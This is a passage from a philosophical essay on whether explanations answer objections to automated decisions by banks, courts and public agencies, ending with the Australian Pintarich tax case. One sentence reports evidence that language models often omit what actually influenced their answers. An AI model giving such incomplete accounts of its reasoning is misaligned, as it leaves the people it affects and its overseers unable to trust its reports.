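4. So an automated decision violates her dignity, even if it is correct and she knows how the system reached it.

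Orwat and colleagues claim only that such treatment can violate dignity, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out criteria for telling when it does. They also concede that anyone who processes personal data treats people as numbers, even when humans make the decision. They see full automation as distinctive because the decision is usually based on nothing else about the person. But the bank clerk's decision is based on nothing else either. If that treats the applicant as an object, the bank could correct it by changing its rule, and it could still use the computer.

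The bank wants interest from the applicant and she wants money from the bank, and neither wrongs the other by wanting it. The bank would treat her as a mere object only if it dealt with her as though she had no reasons or purposes of her own. A bank that publishes its formula, defends its weights and corrects its mistakes treats her rather differently, because people don't explain themselves to objects. Orwat and colleagues object to opaque systems partly because people may not know what criteria they are consenting to, and a full explanation removes that part of the complaint.

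Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends a version of the dignity argument that a full explanation does not answer. She starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. Some decisions can take away a person's liberty or life, and some decision-makers have special duties to the person affected, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. In such cases, Susienka argues, recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing this judgement for this person while aware of what it will do to her life. A computer cannot do this, and an official who only reports the computer's result does not. The defendant is therefore denied something she was entitled to, even if every expert agrees that her sentence is correct.

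Susienka thinks the people who hand the decision to a machine also lose something. A judge who must apply a punishment in person has to keep asking whether it is the right one, and a society that automates sentencing gives its members fewer occasions to ask.

The clerk with the pocket calculator does no better than the computer by this standard, because she sends the refusal without making the judgement her own. Susienka would probably accept that, since she also objects to turning grave moments into bureaucratic ones. But then her argument supports a particular kind of human decision, which many people judged by humans never get. Her argument is also a poor fit for the loan, because she expects the decisions that need protection to be those about liberty, health and relationships, though she leaves the exact boundary to public debate.

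It is also unclear why the person who bears the weight of a decision must be the one who makes it. If a laboratory machine finds a fatal disease in a blood sample, a doctor who did not analyse the sample can still tell the patient with full respect. Susienka might answer that a diagnosis is a finding of fact, while a prison sentence is something one person does to another. That seems right, and it limits the argument to decisions that do something to people. Refusing a loan falls in between, since it is partly a forecast and partly a choice about whom to help.

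Some people would rather not have a human examine their case. Someone with gambling debts, for example, may find it far more humiliating for a stranger to read her bank statements than for a computer to process them. Susienka accepts that people who have met biased officials may prefer an AI system, and she would not stop them from having one, though she takes the preference as a sign that institutions have failed them. Susienka could say that people who prefer the machine are choosing the lesser of two indignities. That is a fair description of a defendant facing prejudiced judges, but it is strained when applied to the gambler, who wants privacy and may see no indignity in being judged by a computer.

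Whether such preferences count against a right to a human decision depends on what the right requires. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) distinguishes three duties the right might impose: to let people opt out of automated decisions, to let them appeal to a human, and not to automate the decision at all, whatever they prefer. Only the third duty would force a human decision on the gambler.

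### What the rule never asked

In a variation of the loan case, the applicant did miss a payment, and the record is accurate. She missed it because the bank had merged two of its branches, closed her old account and cancelled her standing order with it. The formula doesn't account for who caused a missed payment, so the computer calculates a 0.77 probability that she will repay and refuses the loan. A loan officer who opened the file would find the bank's letter about the merger and see that the missed payment is no evidence of whether the applicant pays her debts. Without that missed payment, the probability is 0.89, which is comfortably enough for the loan.

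The bank's correction procedure doesn't help the applicant, because there is no false entry to correct. The explanation is also complete. The injustice is that a missed payment lowered her score by 0.9, and the bank truthfully told her so.

She is missing what writers on algorithms call individual justice. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, describes it as the idea that each case needs assessing on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. That conclusion follows only if nobody can list in advance everything that might make a case different, and a program can use only what its designers listed or what it found in past cases. If both are true, the program will eventually be used to judge someone whose case depends on something it cannot take into account but a human might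 notice.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from facts about populations, with the law's older practice of carefully evaluating the individual. She argues that the growing use of such algorithms in judicial decisions is incompatible with law's commitment to individualised justice. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, complain that algorithms often rely too heavily on what can be put into numbers and leave out the rest. The merger letter is an example of such evidence, since it is a page of prose in the applicant's file but enters the formula as a 1.

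At least one official body has applied similar reasoning to credit. Orwat and colleagues report that Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the exclusive use of protected characteristics in automated lending, and also stressed that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging an individual's creditworthiness.

The obvious reply is that a clerk would also refuse the applicant, even with the merger letter in front of her, if the bank forbade her to depart from the formula. The bank could also make the computer less rigid by programming it to hold back any refusal when the file contains an unread letter, or by adding a factor for payments missed through the bank's fault. On this view, the applicant is objecting to a rule that allows no exceptions, and should complain to whoever wrote it.

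That reply is right about the clerk but less convincing about the program. Once the bank has added its new factor, the next applicant will have missed a payment because her employer's payroll system failed, and the one after that because of a postal strike. The bank can add a factor for each, but only after that applicant has been refused. The defender of individual justice wants somebody who can recognise a relevant fact that nobody put on the list. Whether that somebody has to be human is an open question, but a fixed formula cannot do it.

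Taken literally, the Finnish tribunal's objection to generalising would leave a lender with very little basis for a decision. The officer who disregards the missed payment is also generalising. She assumes that people who miss payments through a bank's mistake are no likelier than others to default. She may never have met the applicant, so everything she infers comes from what she knows of other people. Even the applicant's own long record of paying on time is evidence about the future only because people with such records usually go on paying.

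Susienka has the same problem when she writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. If 23 in every 100 applicants with these details fail to repay, the bank knows something about the risk of lending to this applicant, though not whether she will repay. Susienka's better point is that a person deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". The officer has an advantage over the formula because she has seen why the payment was late and can pick a more fitting comparison on the spot. Individual justice in this weaker sense is worth having, but it is a matter of degree, and a program that took in more of the file would provide more of it.

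An officer who can consider the merger letter can also be swayed by the applicant's accent. Tasioulas cites *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in human judgement, which reports that one American asylum judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Tasioulas suggests that some apparent noise reflects cases with several equally reasonable answers, none of them best. This may explain why two careful judges disagree about a hard case, but it can hardly explain a gap of 83 percentage points unless the judges saw very different applicants. Someone with an ordinary case may be safer under a rule that ignores her individuality.

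### Being heard

The applicant with the cancelled standing order might object less to the missing factor than to not being asked about the cancellation, which she could have explained in two sentences. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the most influential account of why asking matters. He argued that the way the affected person takes part distinguishes adjudication from other ways of settling things. Voters take part in an election by voting, parties to a contract by negotiating, and litigants by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. If the judge decides without regard to those arguments, the litigant has not really taken part, however sensible the result.

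Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, gave a reason to think people are entitled to this. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he argued that law treats people as having their own views on how a rule applies to them. Applying a rule to a person differs from deciding whether to demolish an unsafe building because it requires paying attention to her own account of what she did and why.

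Together the two views yield an argument against machine decisions. People have their own views about how a rule applies to them, and respecting those views requires a decision-maker to let them argue and to take their arguments into account. A machine cannot respond to an argument as an argument, so a person judged by a machine has not been heard. An explanation doesn't change that, because it gives the applicant the bank's reasons after the decision is made, when she needed to give the bank her own view while it could still affect the outcome.

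A clerk who decides car loans also gives the applicant no hearing, and few people believe that a bank must hold one before refusing a loan. Fuller was describing courts and similar bodies, so his argument applies naturally to bail, perhaps to the loss of benefits, and only by extension to lending. Even in bail and benefits cases, it counts against many human procedures too. An official who decides benefit claims from a form, and never reads the box marked "other information", gives the claimant no more of a hearing than a program does.

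An explanation helps with one part of the complaint. A commentary published by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, draws on Waldron to argue that law depends on ordinary people making sense of it, applying it to themselves or contesting its application. People who lose that ability become "dominated spectators rather than participating citizens". The commentary's example is SyRI, a system that the Dutch social affairs ministry adopted in 2014 to flag people in particular areas who might be breaking social security rules. A Dutch court later struck it down. Someone whom SyRI flagged might not know why, or even that it had happened, and so had nothing definite to dispute. Full reasons would have given her a case to make, but would not have guaranteed that anyone would hear it.

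The claim that machines cannot respond to arguments is also weaker than it was when all automated decisions came from formulas like the one for the loan. Suppose the applicant can type her two sentences into a conversational system built on a language model. It searches the file, finds the merger letter, removes the missed payment from her score and grants the loan. Her good argument changed the result, whereas a loan officer at the end of a long afternoon might skim the same two sentences and sign the refusal. If being heard means that a good argument has its proper effect on the decision, the applicant did better with the machine.

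A writer in The Nation (2026) insists that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing" and cannot reproduce the feeling of having your argument heard. Experiments can measure whether people feel heard, but it is harder to settle whether the machine deliberates. Saying that it computes is not enough, because the question is whether anything that computes could also deliberate.

A more useful doubt is whether the substance of the applicant's argument affected the decision. The system may have granted the loan because she wrote politely, or at length, or in the style of successful complaints. A regulator could test for this by rewording the argument while keeping its substance, and then by changing the substance while keeping the style. If the decisions change with the style and not the substance, the system was not responding to her argument. Its own statement that it considered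 her argument would not be enough to show that it did, because there is evidence that language models often leave out what influenced their answers. Human judges would presumably fail some of these tests too, though it is much harder to have a judge hear the same case twice.

Tasioulas takes the doubt further with the example of Lex Machina, a program that predicts who will win American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It uses information such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims, not the law in past decisions. If a court replaced its judges with a program of this kind, it might reach the same result as a judge in almost every case. But from a complete and accurate explanation, the loser would learn that law firms like hers tend to lose before judges like this one. She would then know for certain that nobody had considered her argument,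 a complaint that full reasons might have answered in another case.

Suppose, though, that a system passes every test anyone can devise, and that it reliably responds to good arguments because they are good. Whether it understands them would still be an open question. Some philosophers think that understanding is simply this reliable response to reasons. Others think it requires a mind that grasps what it would mean for the claim to be true. If the second group is right, the applicant's arguments have influenced the decision without anyone having understood them. That is a stranger and smaller grievance than the one Fuller's argument began with, because her arguments have had all the influence they deserve.

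### Standing in the defendant's place

What might still trouble her is that the machine has nothing at stake in decisions of this kind and never could have. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, build a theory on this point. They notice that people often defend human judges as a safeguard against the disastrous errors of machines, and they expect that defence to wear thin as the machines improve. Their own does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes:

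1. In a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be open to the effects of such decisions, so that the judge and the person judged could, in some meaningful sense, change places.
2. A machine cannot change places with a defendant, since nobody can put it on trial or punish it.
3. So a machine that judges defendants violates democratic equality, even if its verdicts are excellent.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this ideal role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that a jury of her neighbours might one day try her. They think this makes jurors judge with the thought "there but for the grace of God" in mind, and makes the verdict something a community does to itself. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

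In this argument, unlike the others, the clerk differs from the computer, because she may need a loan next year and the bank would score her by the same formula.

It is less clear how much this difference matters. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. A democracy may need role-reversible human judges to secure those ends, but it might secure them another way with machine judges. Suppose we want judges to be liable to punishment themselves because this makes them reluctant to punish cruelly. A legislature could forbid cruel sentences, test the machine on thousands of invented cases and withdraw it if it imposed a cruel sentence. A defendant before that machine might be safer from cruelty than one who relies on a human judge to imagine being punished.

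Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can resist this only by denying that reversibility is valuable for what it brings about, and they do seem to deny it. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they say that it gives a deontic reason for keeping human judgement, meaning one that holds whatever the consequences, even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense. The disagreement is then about whether a defendant is owed a judge who is subject to the law as she is, even if this brings no further benefit. The argument offers little to persuade someone who does not already find that idea plausible.

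It is also unclear what "meaningful" covers. The asylum judge is usually a citizen who will never need asylum, and a wealthy judge is unlikely to lose her home over unpaid rent. It is logically possible for them to change places with the people before them. If that is enough, it is hard to see why it should comfort anyone, and if it isn't, many human judges fail the test along with the machines. One could also look for reciprocity among the people who adopt the rule. The bank's managers borrow money too, and if the bank scores them by its own formula, they are vulnerable to it whether a person or a machine does the arithmetic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably object that the managers never face the applicant, and that the thought of changing places with her is supposed to humble the decision-maker while judging her.

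### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later article connects role-reversibility to mercy. They argue that a judge who can imagine herself as the defendant is more willing to be merciful, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. In a lecture summarized in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez supports this by arguing that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The summary concludes, more cautiously than the article, that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice.

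If that is what mercy is, a court that could completely explain every sentence by reference to its rules would never have shown any. A defendant might therefore be unable to have both full reasons and a merciful judge.

Tasioulas rejects this picture of mercy. He thinks mercy has a rational basis and is not uniquely impossible to codify. There are good reasons to treat someone more leniently than she deserves, such as her repentance or an abusive childhood, and they rest on a charitable concern for her welfare. A programmer could therefore build a machine that handed down suitably merciful sentences and explained them. But the machine could not respond to her troubles as a fellow human being. Tasioulas concludes that the same merciful sentence has a different significance depending on whether a human or a machine passes it.

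His version is more plausible, since judges do give reasons for leniency and other judges find them persuasive. It also leaves little for the machine to get wrong. The defendant serves the same two years instead of four, for the same stated reasons, and lacks only the knowledge that another person took pity on her. Many people would care about that, but probably not many would serve an extra year to get it.

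### Answering for the judgement

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has worked with offenders who say they would prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas, who quotes her, sides with the offenders. He reasons that punishing someone treats her as responsible for what she did, which is a form of respect that nobody extends to small children or animals. He suggests that fully expressing this respect requires a judge who can also take responsibility. A human judge can freely commit herself to upholding the law and answer for applying it to this defendant. A machine can do neither, so its sentence lacks something of value even when it is correct and the defendant understands it completely.

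Grant and colleagues reached a similar view through their computer-modelled jurors. Tasioulas offers his view as a suggestion and leaves open how much weight the value carries in a particular case. He adds a related value, solidarity, which exists when the judge and the person judged both use their reason to work out what the same law requires of them.

The people who designed the machine and those who chose to use it can all be held to account. Tasioulas grants this but finds their responsibility distant and spread among many people. A bank could make one manager answer for every refusal as if he had written it himself. The applicant would then know whom to blame, but she still could not say that anyone had taken responsibility for deciding about her, because the manager decided on a policy and has never heard of her.

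The clerk has no discretion over the result, but she could refuse to post the letter, or resign, and if the formula were vicious enough we would blame her for doing neither. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's remark that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires is also a question about whether to follow it. A person who applies a rule can always ask that question, even when her employer would rather she didn't, whereas a computer applies a vicious formula the same way it applies a decent one. This difference does more to protect the public from terrible rules than to help the applicant in an ordinary refusal.

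Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he has compared machines with ideal judges, when real judges may be hurried, explain little and answer to nobody in practice. He replies that we can intelligibly hope for the qualities of an ideal judge from human decision-makers, but not from AI systems. That is a good reason for a society to keep its human judges and try to improve them. It is less help to a defendant facing a bad judge today, who gets none of those qualities and possibly a worse sentence as well.

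His argument may concern society more than the defendant. He proposes that part of the right to a human decision could be a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, though the society has some freedom to choose which. If so, the loan applicant cannot claim that a human had to decide her case. She could share a complaint with everyone else about living in a dehumanised society, but the bank would not have wronged her in particular.

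Solove and Matsumi argue more generally against giving such decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to weigh and may never be. In their view, machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans and often remain biased, so it is wrong to picture a machine as a human decision-maker with the bias removed. They add that some of the human traits that cause great trouble also have great virtues.

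Much depends on what sympathy is for. It may lead an officer to look twice at the applicant's file and find the merger letter. If that is its purpose, a system that noticed such things as reliably would serve her just as well. But she may want sympathy for its own sake, as a defendant may want a judge's pity. Greater accuracy could not replace that, though it is doubtful that a bank owes her sympathy. A criminal court about to take years of someone's life is more likely to owe it.

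### What an explanation repairs

Each of these arguments keeps some force once the person has full reasons, but the dignity argument is weakened the most. When the bank gives the applicant reasons she can examine and dispute, it treats her as someone capable of reasoning, so it is hard to maintain that it treated her as a mere object. Susienka's demand that someone bear the weight of the decision remains, but it has force mainly where liberty or health is at stake.

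An explanation partly repairs the failure to judge the applicant as an individual and the failure to hear her, because it makes it possible to correct them. If she knows the formula, she can see that it did not take into account why her payment was late, and she knows what to say about it. Whether that gets her the loan depends on whether a person or system can consider her answer and make an exception. A hearing after the refusal at least lets her be heard before the matter is closed, but without any hearing the explanation only shows her more exactly what she was not allowed to say.

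Giving reasons does not answer the complaints about reciprocity and answerability, because even a full and honest explanation cannot make a computer subject to the rule it applies or responsible for applying it. These complaints also distinguish the computer most clearly from a human clerk, so they come closest to being objections to the machine itself. They are most persuasive when a court punishes someone and fairly weak when a bank turns down a car loan.

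## Can a machine's decision count as the decision of a court or public authority?

Some decisions count only if the right person or body makes them. Suppose a man steals a bicycle, and his neighbour locks him in a cellar for the three months a court would have imposed. The neighbour reads him the statute, explains the punishment and treats him decently. The thief has still not served a sentence, because only a court can pass one, and a better explanation would not change that.

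Several writers object to machine decisions in public life because they think nobody with the authority to decide has decided. They would object even if the decision neither harmed nor insulted the person judged. Their objection concerns courts, tax offices and welfare agencies, which act for everyone. It mostly doesn't apply to the bank, since it lends its own money in its own name.

### Deciding in the public's name

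Alon Harel, a legal scholar in Jerusalem, has made the argument with two colleagues, Gadi Perl and Avihay Dorfman. As Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, set it out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good the results are.
2. Public decisions are of this kind. Officials make them in the name of all, and their legitimacy depends on the agent who makes them.
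3. To decide in everyone's name, an agent must decide in a way that is open to public discussion and debate. More concretely, the decision must be transparent, the public must be able to participate in it, and people must be able to challenge it.
4. AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, or meet them too weakly, and the cause lies in their structure rather than in a passing stage of the technology.
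5. So decisions by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions, and a state that relies on them heavily distances the public from decisions it ought to be the author of.

An explanation satisfies at most one of the three conditions in the third step. Suppose a welfare agency publishes its model and sends every refused claimant a faithful account of the decision. Citizens can then see the decisions, but seeing a decision doesn't make anyone its author. A Swede can read every Norwegian tax rule and the ministry's reasons for it without making any of those rules a Swedish decision. People also usually want transparency so that they can find and fix faults. But if the first step is right, a decision can be perfectly understood, with no inaccuracy or bias to find in the result, and still be defective because of who made it.

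Explanation is still useful, because people cannot challenge a decision they cannot see. Dorfman and Harel's position resembles Lazar's view that explanation is necessary for legitimate power but does not create it.

The argument has a gap between its last two steps. If algorithms *often* fail the conditions, some may pass. A benefits formula that a parliament debated line by line, and that claimants can challenge before a tribunal, seems to meet all three. To conclude "cannot", Dorfman and Harel have to rely on the claim that the failure is structural. That claim is plausible for a neural network, whose weights come from a training process in which no citizen or legislator has a say, but much less plausible for a formula with two factors and a cut-off.

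Human officials also find these conditions hard to meet. An official who refuses a benefit claim alone at her desk does not consult the public. The public participates, if at all, by electing the people who wrote the rules and by using the tribunals that hear appeals. Anyone who thinks this indirect participation is enough when an official decides needs to explain why it is not enough when her agency installs a program. One possible answer is that the official is herself a citizen, whom other citizens can question. That answer is close to Tasioulas's point about answerability, and it makes the objection depend on the official actually having to answer to somebody.

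### Reasons that fit the lawmaker's aims

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy. The problem of publicity in public authority*, also start from democracy but give explanations a larger role. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that citizens must be treated as equals and be able to see that they are. On this account, courts and agencies get their authority from the elected assembly. Their decisions are legitimate only if they serve the assembly's ends, the reasons for them fit those ends, and the people affected have access to those reasons.

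Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg give the example of a speeding fine. The police may fine a motorist if they can show that his car exceeded the limit. They may not fine him for driving a sports car, even if sports cars speed more often, because the law forbids speeding and the fine has to rest on something he did. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg think machine learning tends to produce reasons like the sports car, since it classifies people by their similarity to others, and that it also tends to hide those reasons. They distinguish several layers of opacity, and an explanation could remove some more easily than others. For example, a company can disclose its trade secrets, but researchers may not know why one network design works better than another.

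If legitimacy consists in having reasons of the right kind and making them accessible, a machine's decision could in principle be legitimate, and the complaint about who decided would become a complaint about reasons. *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* proposes a standard that such reasons might meet, based on the ideal of public reason. Roughly, this ideal holds that people with power should justify its use on grounds that citizens with different values could accept. The standard would not satisfy Dorfman and Harel, because it governs what the justification contains and leaves open who decided.

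Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg eventually accept even opaque systems, if the decision to introduce the system is itself public and reasoned and the bodies that hear appeals do not use machine learning. They also see no loss when a machine replaces officials who never gave reasons. A police officer cannot say much about how she matches a driver to the photograph on his licence, so a roadside camera may do the matching instead.

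This compromise requires the government to explain why it introduced the software, but not to give reasons for each decision. A claimant could therefore receive a refusal that nobody can explain. She could appeal to a human tribunal, but with no reasons to examine, the tribunal would have to decide her claim from the beginning. That might suit her, but it would undermine the aim of a ministry that bought the software to save work.

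### What officials work out together

In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, the legal scholar Frost (2024) locates the public character of a decision in officials' dealings with one another and with elected representatives. Frost describes public administrations as communities of practice, whose members argue, criticise and build on each other's work. They rely on both written rules and practical knowledge that no manual contains. This activity allows an administration to follow the public's varied and changing view of its own interests and turn that view into decisions. Frost believes this gives unelected officials some democratic legitimacy, because it protects citizens from arbitrary power.

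Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office notice over lunch that refusals for missed appointments have doubled since a bus route closed. One of them tells her manager, the manager tells the ministry, and a minister who is about to face questions in parliament changes the rule. If software had issued the refusals, each might have been correct under the old rule, and each claimant might have received a faithful explanation. But each explanation would have covered only that claimant's case, and the caseworkers would not have had the conversation that led to the rule change.

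This is why Frost expects the problem to persist even if engineers overcome bias and opacity. In Frost's view, machine-learning models work with a kind of knowledge that is largely incompatible with what keeps such communities going. Even an unbiased model that everybody can read doesn't take part in the community.

Frost claims that publicness becomes impoverished, which is a matter of degree. It doesn't follow that any particular automated refusal lacks authority, and an office that automates its reminder letters while its staff still discuss difficult claims may lose very little. Frost may also value unwritten knowledge too highly, since the shared understanding in a benefits office may include prejudice against people from one housing estate as well as useful facts, such as the closure of a bus route. The argument is most convincing as a warning about what happens to an institution over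 the years as fewer people in it handle cases.

### A rule that parliament adopts

A parliament could debate a benefits formula in public, vote for it and order that a computer apply it. The public would then have made the rule through its representatives, and the agency would use the computer as a clerk uses a pocket calculator. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a 2017 count of 29 Australian legislative provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that expressly authorise computers to decide on an official's behalf.

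A state can act even through a process that involves no judgement about the individual. In 1969 the United States drew birthdays by lot to set the order in which it would draft young men. Nobody deliberated about any particular man, yet his call-up was plainly an act of the state, because people with the authority to choose a lottery had chosen one.

This seems a good answer for any rule that lawmakers can read before they adopt it. It is weaker when the system learns the rule afterwards. Legislators who vote to let an agency train a model on past cases do not know what will later count against a claimant, so they have not voted for it. Dorfman and Harel could say that the public was the author of the decision to buy the system, but not of the rule it applies. An explanation could do more here than they allow. If the agency published the rule its model had learned, and parliament had a real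 opportunity to reject it, the rule would start to look like one the public had adopted.

Much depends on whether the adoption is public in fact as well as in form. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined what 23 agencies with statutory power to automate decisions disclosed about their use of automation. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four agencies acknowledged that they used automated decision-making, ten never mentioned it, and none had published a policy on it. A citizen dealing with one of the other 19 could read the statute and still not know whether a computer had decided her case. It is hard to call her the author of that arrangement, even indirectly.

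### Institutions without a single mind

Companies make contracts and ministries issue permits without any one person thinking through each act. A minister may never see most of the letters sent in her name. Three judges can decide an appeal by two votes to one even when the two in the majority disagree about the reason, so no single chain of reasoning lies behind the court's result. We still say that the company agreed, the ministry refused and the court ruled. If an institution can decide without one mind behind the decision, a machine's lack of a mind doesn't show that the institution has failed to decide.

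A defender of human deciders can point out that people were involved throughout and that one of them could have stopped the letter. But people also design, buy and supervise software, and they can switch it off. The remaining difference is how closely anyone was involved in the individual case. It isn't obvious that authority depends on this closeness, and Dorfman and Harel's argument doesn't require it to. Their conditions concern debate and challenge, and a large ministry may meet them better than a single magistrate. Having an official sign the computer's draft would not meet them, because her signature doesn't open the draft to debate. Perl, in *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, considers the usual emphasis on human oversight inadequate to protect fundamental rights.

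People pay automated speeding fines and tax assessments every day with little protest that no human decided, but this is weak evidence that such decisions are legitimate, because the sums are often small and anyone who objects strongly enough can usually get a human to look at the matter. The protests that do arise help show what people mind. Since November 2025, Australian aged-care assessors have had to use a tool that uses the data they collect to compute how much support a person qualifies for. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened and were given less support. The assessors could not override the result. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it, though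 the lower house had yet to pass it.

The people in these cases protested against results they thought were wrong and against assessors who had no power to correct them. Most of them would probably have accepted a generous classification from a computer.

### Fixed rules and discretion

The replies so far work best for fixed rules. A speeding fine follows from the measured speed, the speed limit and a table of penalties. The authorities set the limit and the penalties before the motorist set out, so little is left to decide when a camera applies them.

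Discretion is different because the legislature has deliberately left part of the decision open. If a statute permits an official to waive a charge where that would be "fair and reasonable", parliament has not decided what fairness requires for a man whose divorce delayed his tax return. Whoever decides that completes the law in his case, so it matters more who has the right to decide. Bateman (2019) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality* that automating legal powers is legally risky because public law assumes that whoever exercises them can understand complex legal texts, respond to changing circumstances and give clear reasons.

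The best-known philosophical worries about machine judges also concern cases the rules do not settle. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, asks whether judges must be human and considers only hard cases, mainly in the appeal courts of common-law countries. His opponents, whom he calls technological evangelists, hope that algorithms will make the law certain and determinate. Lucy replies that judging as lawyers know it requires judgement and leaves room for choice. In his view, a system that fulfilled these hopes would replace adjudication rather than improve it. This argument is not an objection to using a computer to add up parking fines.

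The line between the two kinds of decision can be hard to find in practice, because an apparently fixed rule may contain a choice that a programmer made. Australia's automated search for welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, relied on averaging yearly income. A royal commission found in 2023 that this reliance did not comply with the Social Security Act. The averaging looked like mere arithmetic, and the computer applied it precisely, but parliament had never enacted it as a rule. In that case an explanation bears directly on authority, because anyone who learns how the system calculates debts can compare the method with the statute.

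### Mr Pintarich's letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on appeal whether an official decision requires a mind. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer authorised to exercise certain powers in a Deputy Commissioner's name.

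Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich described a long divorce and a trustee who had controlled his assets, and said he could borrow against some property. He remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. But Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

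Celantano then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter dated 8 December, and the office sent it without him reading it. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including an estimate of the interest. This sum was about $317,700 less than Pintarich owed. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the last day allowed.

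In February the accountant asked the office to confirm the status of the matter. Celantano replied that he was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of it and demanded a further $344,604.90, and in August it told Pintarich that the December letter had been a mistake. It agreed to a partial waiver in May 2016, partly because the letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again to reach a less generous result.

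The trial judge ruled against Pintarich. The judge thought the letter more naturally meant that the lump sum covered the tax and the interest that would build up before payment. Pintarich lost his appeal by two to one, although all three appeal judges disagreed with that reading. They held that anyone in his position would naturally have understood the office to be accepting the lump sum in full settlement.

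Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. They took this test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal, in which the tribunal member had clearly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final. In Pintarich, the letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not made up his mind about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000. Since neither he nor anyone else had reached a conclusion, there was no decision.

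The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair, and that it could leave the public unsure whether to rely on official letters. They thought such situations would be rare. They also refused to let Pintarich argue, for the first time on appeal, that the letter had created a contract or that his reliance on it prevented the office from going back on it. Either argument would have needed evidence that the trial had not covered.

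Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions generally involve a mental process, but warned that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and under section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. He proposed judging the conduct from the outside, by asking whether it fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A dog catcher who sent out a tax demand would not have made a decision, but Celantano was doing the job the tax office employed him to do. Kerr thought that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it unread after it came back with a typing error, the letter would still have been a decision. Similarly, a court's order is a decision even when its wording doesn't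 match what the judge intended.

Kerr distinguished correcting a decision from denying that anyone made it, and said that the law has separate ways to correct one. On his view, his test need not bind the treasury to every misprint. The Deputy Commissioner might have argued that the December letter was a decision with a legal error so serious that he could disregard it, but he chose not to make that argument.

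This case reverses the usual complaint. The citizen wanted the computer's letter to stand, and the public authority argued that none of its officers had decided to waive the interest. The court knew that an officer had filled in some fields, that a template had supplied a sentence and that nobody had read the result. This full and accurate explanation did not help the citizen, because it established that there had been no decision.

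The judgment doesn't show that a computer cannot decide. The sum in the letter included an estimate of some interest, but the system that produced it did not assess whether to waive the rest, so it is hard to argue that the system decided that question. The majority also described their test as a general statement that might not suit every issue. Applying it everywhere would have odd consequences, because an agency could disown any favourable result that no official had thought about. An unfavourable result would not be a decision either, so a claimant refused a benefit would still be without it and might have nothing to ask a court to review.

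### What has changed since

Huggins reports that the High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success. When a senator asked the tax office whether people could rely on its letters, its second commissioner promised to take steps to make the computer-generated ones reliable.

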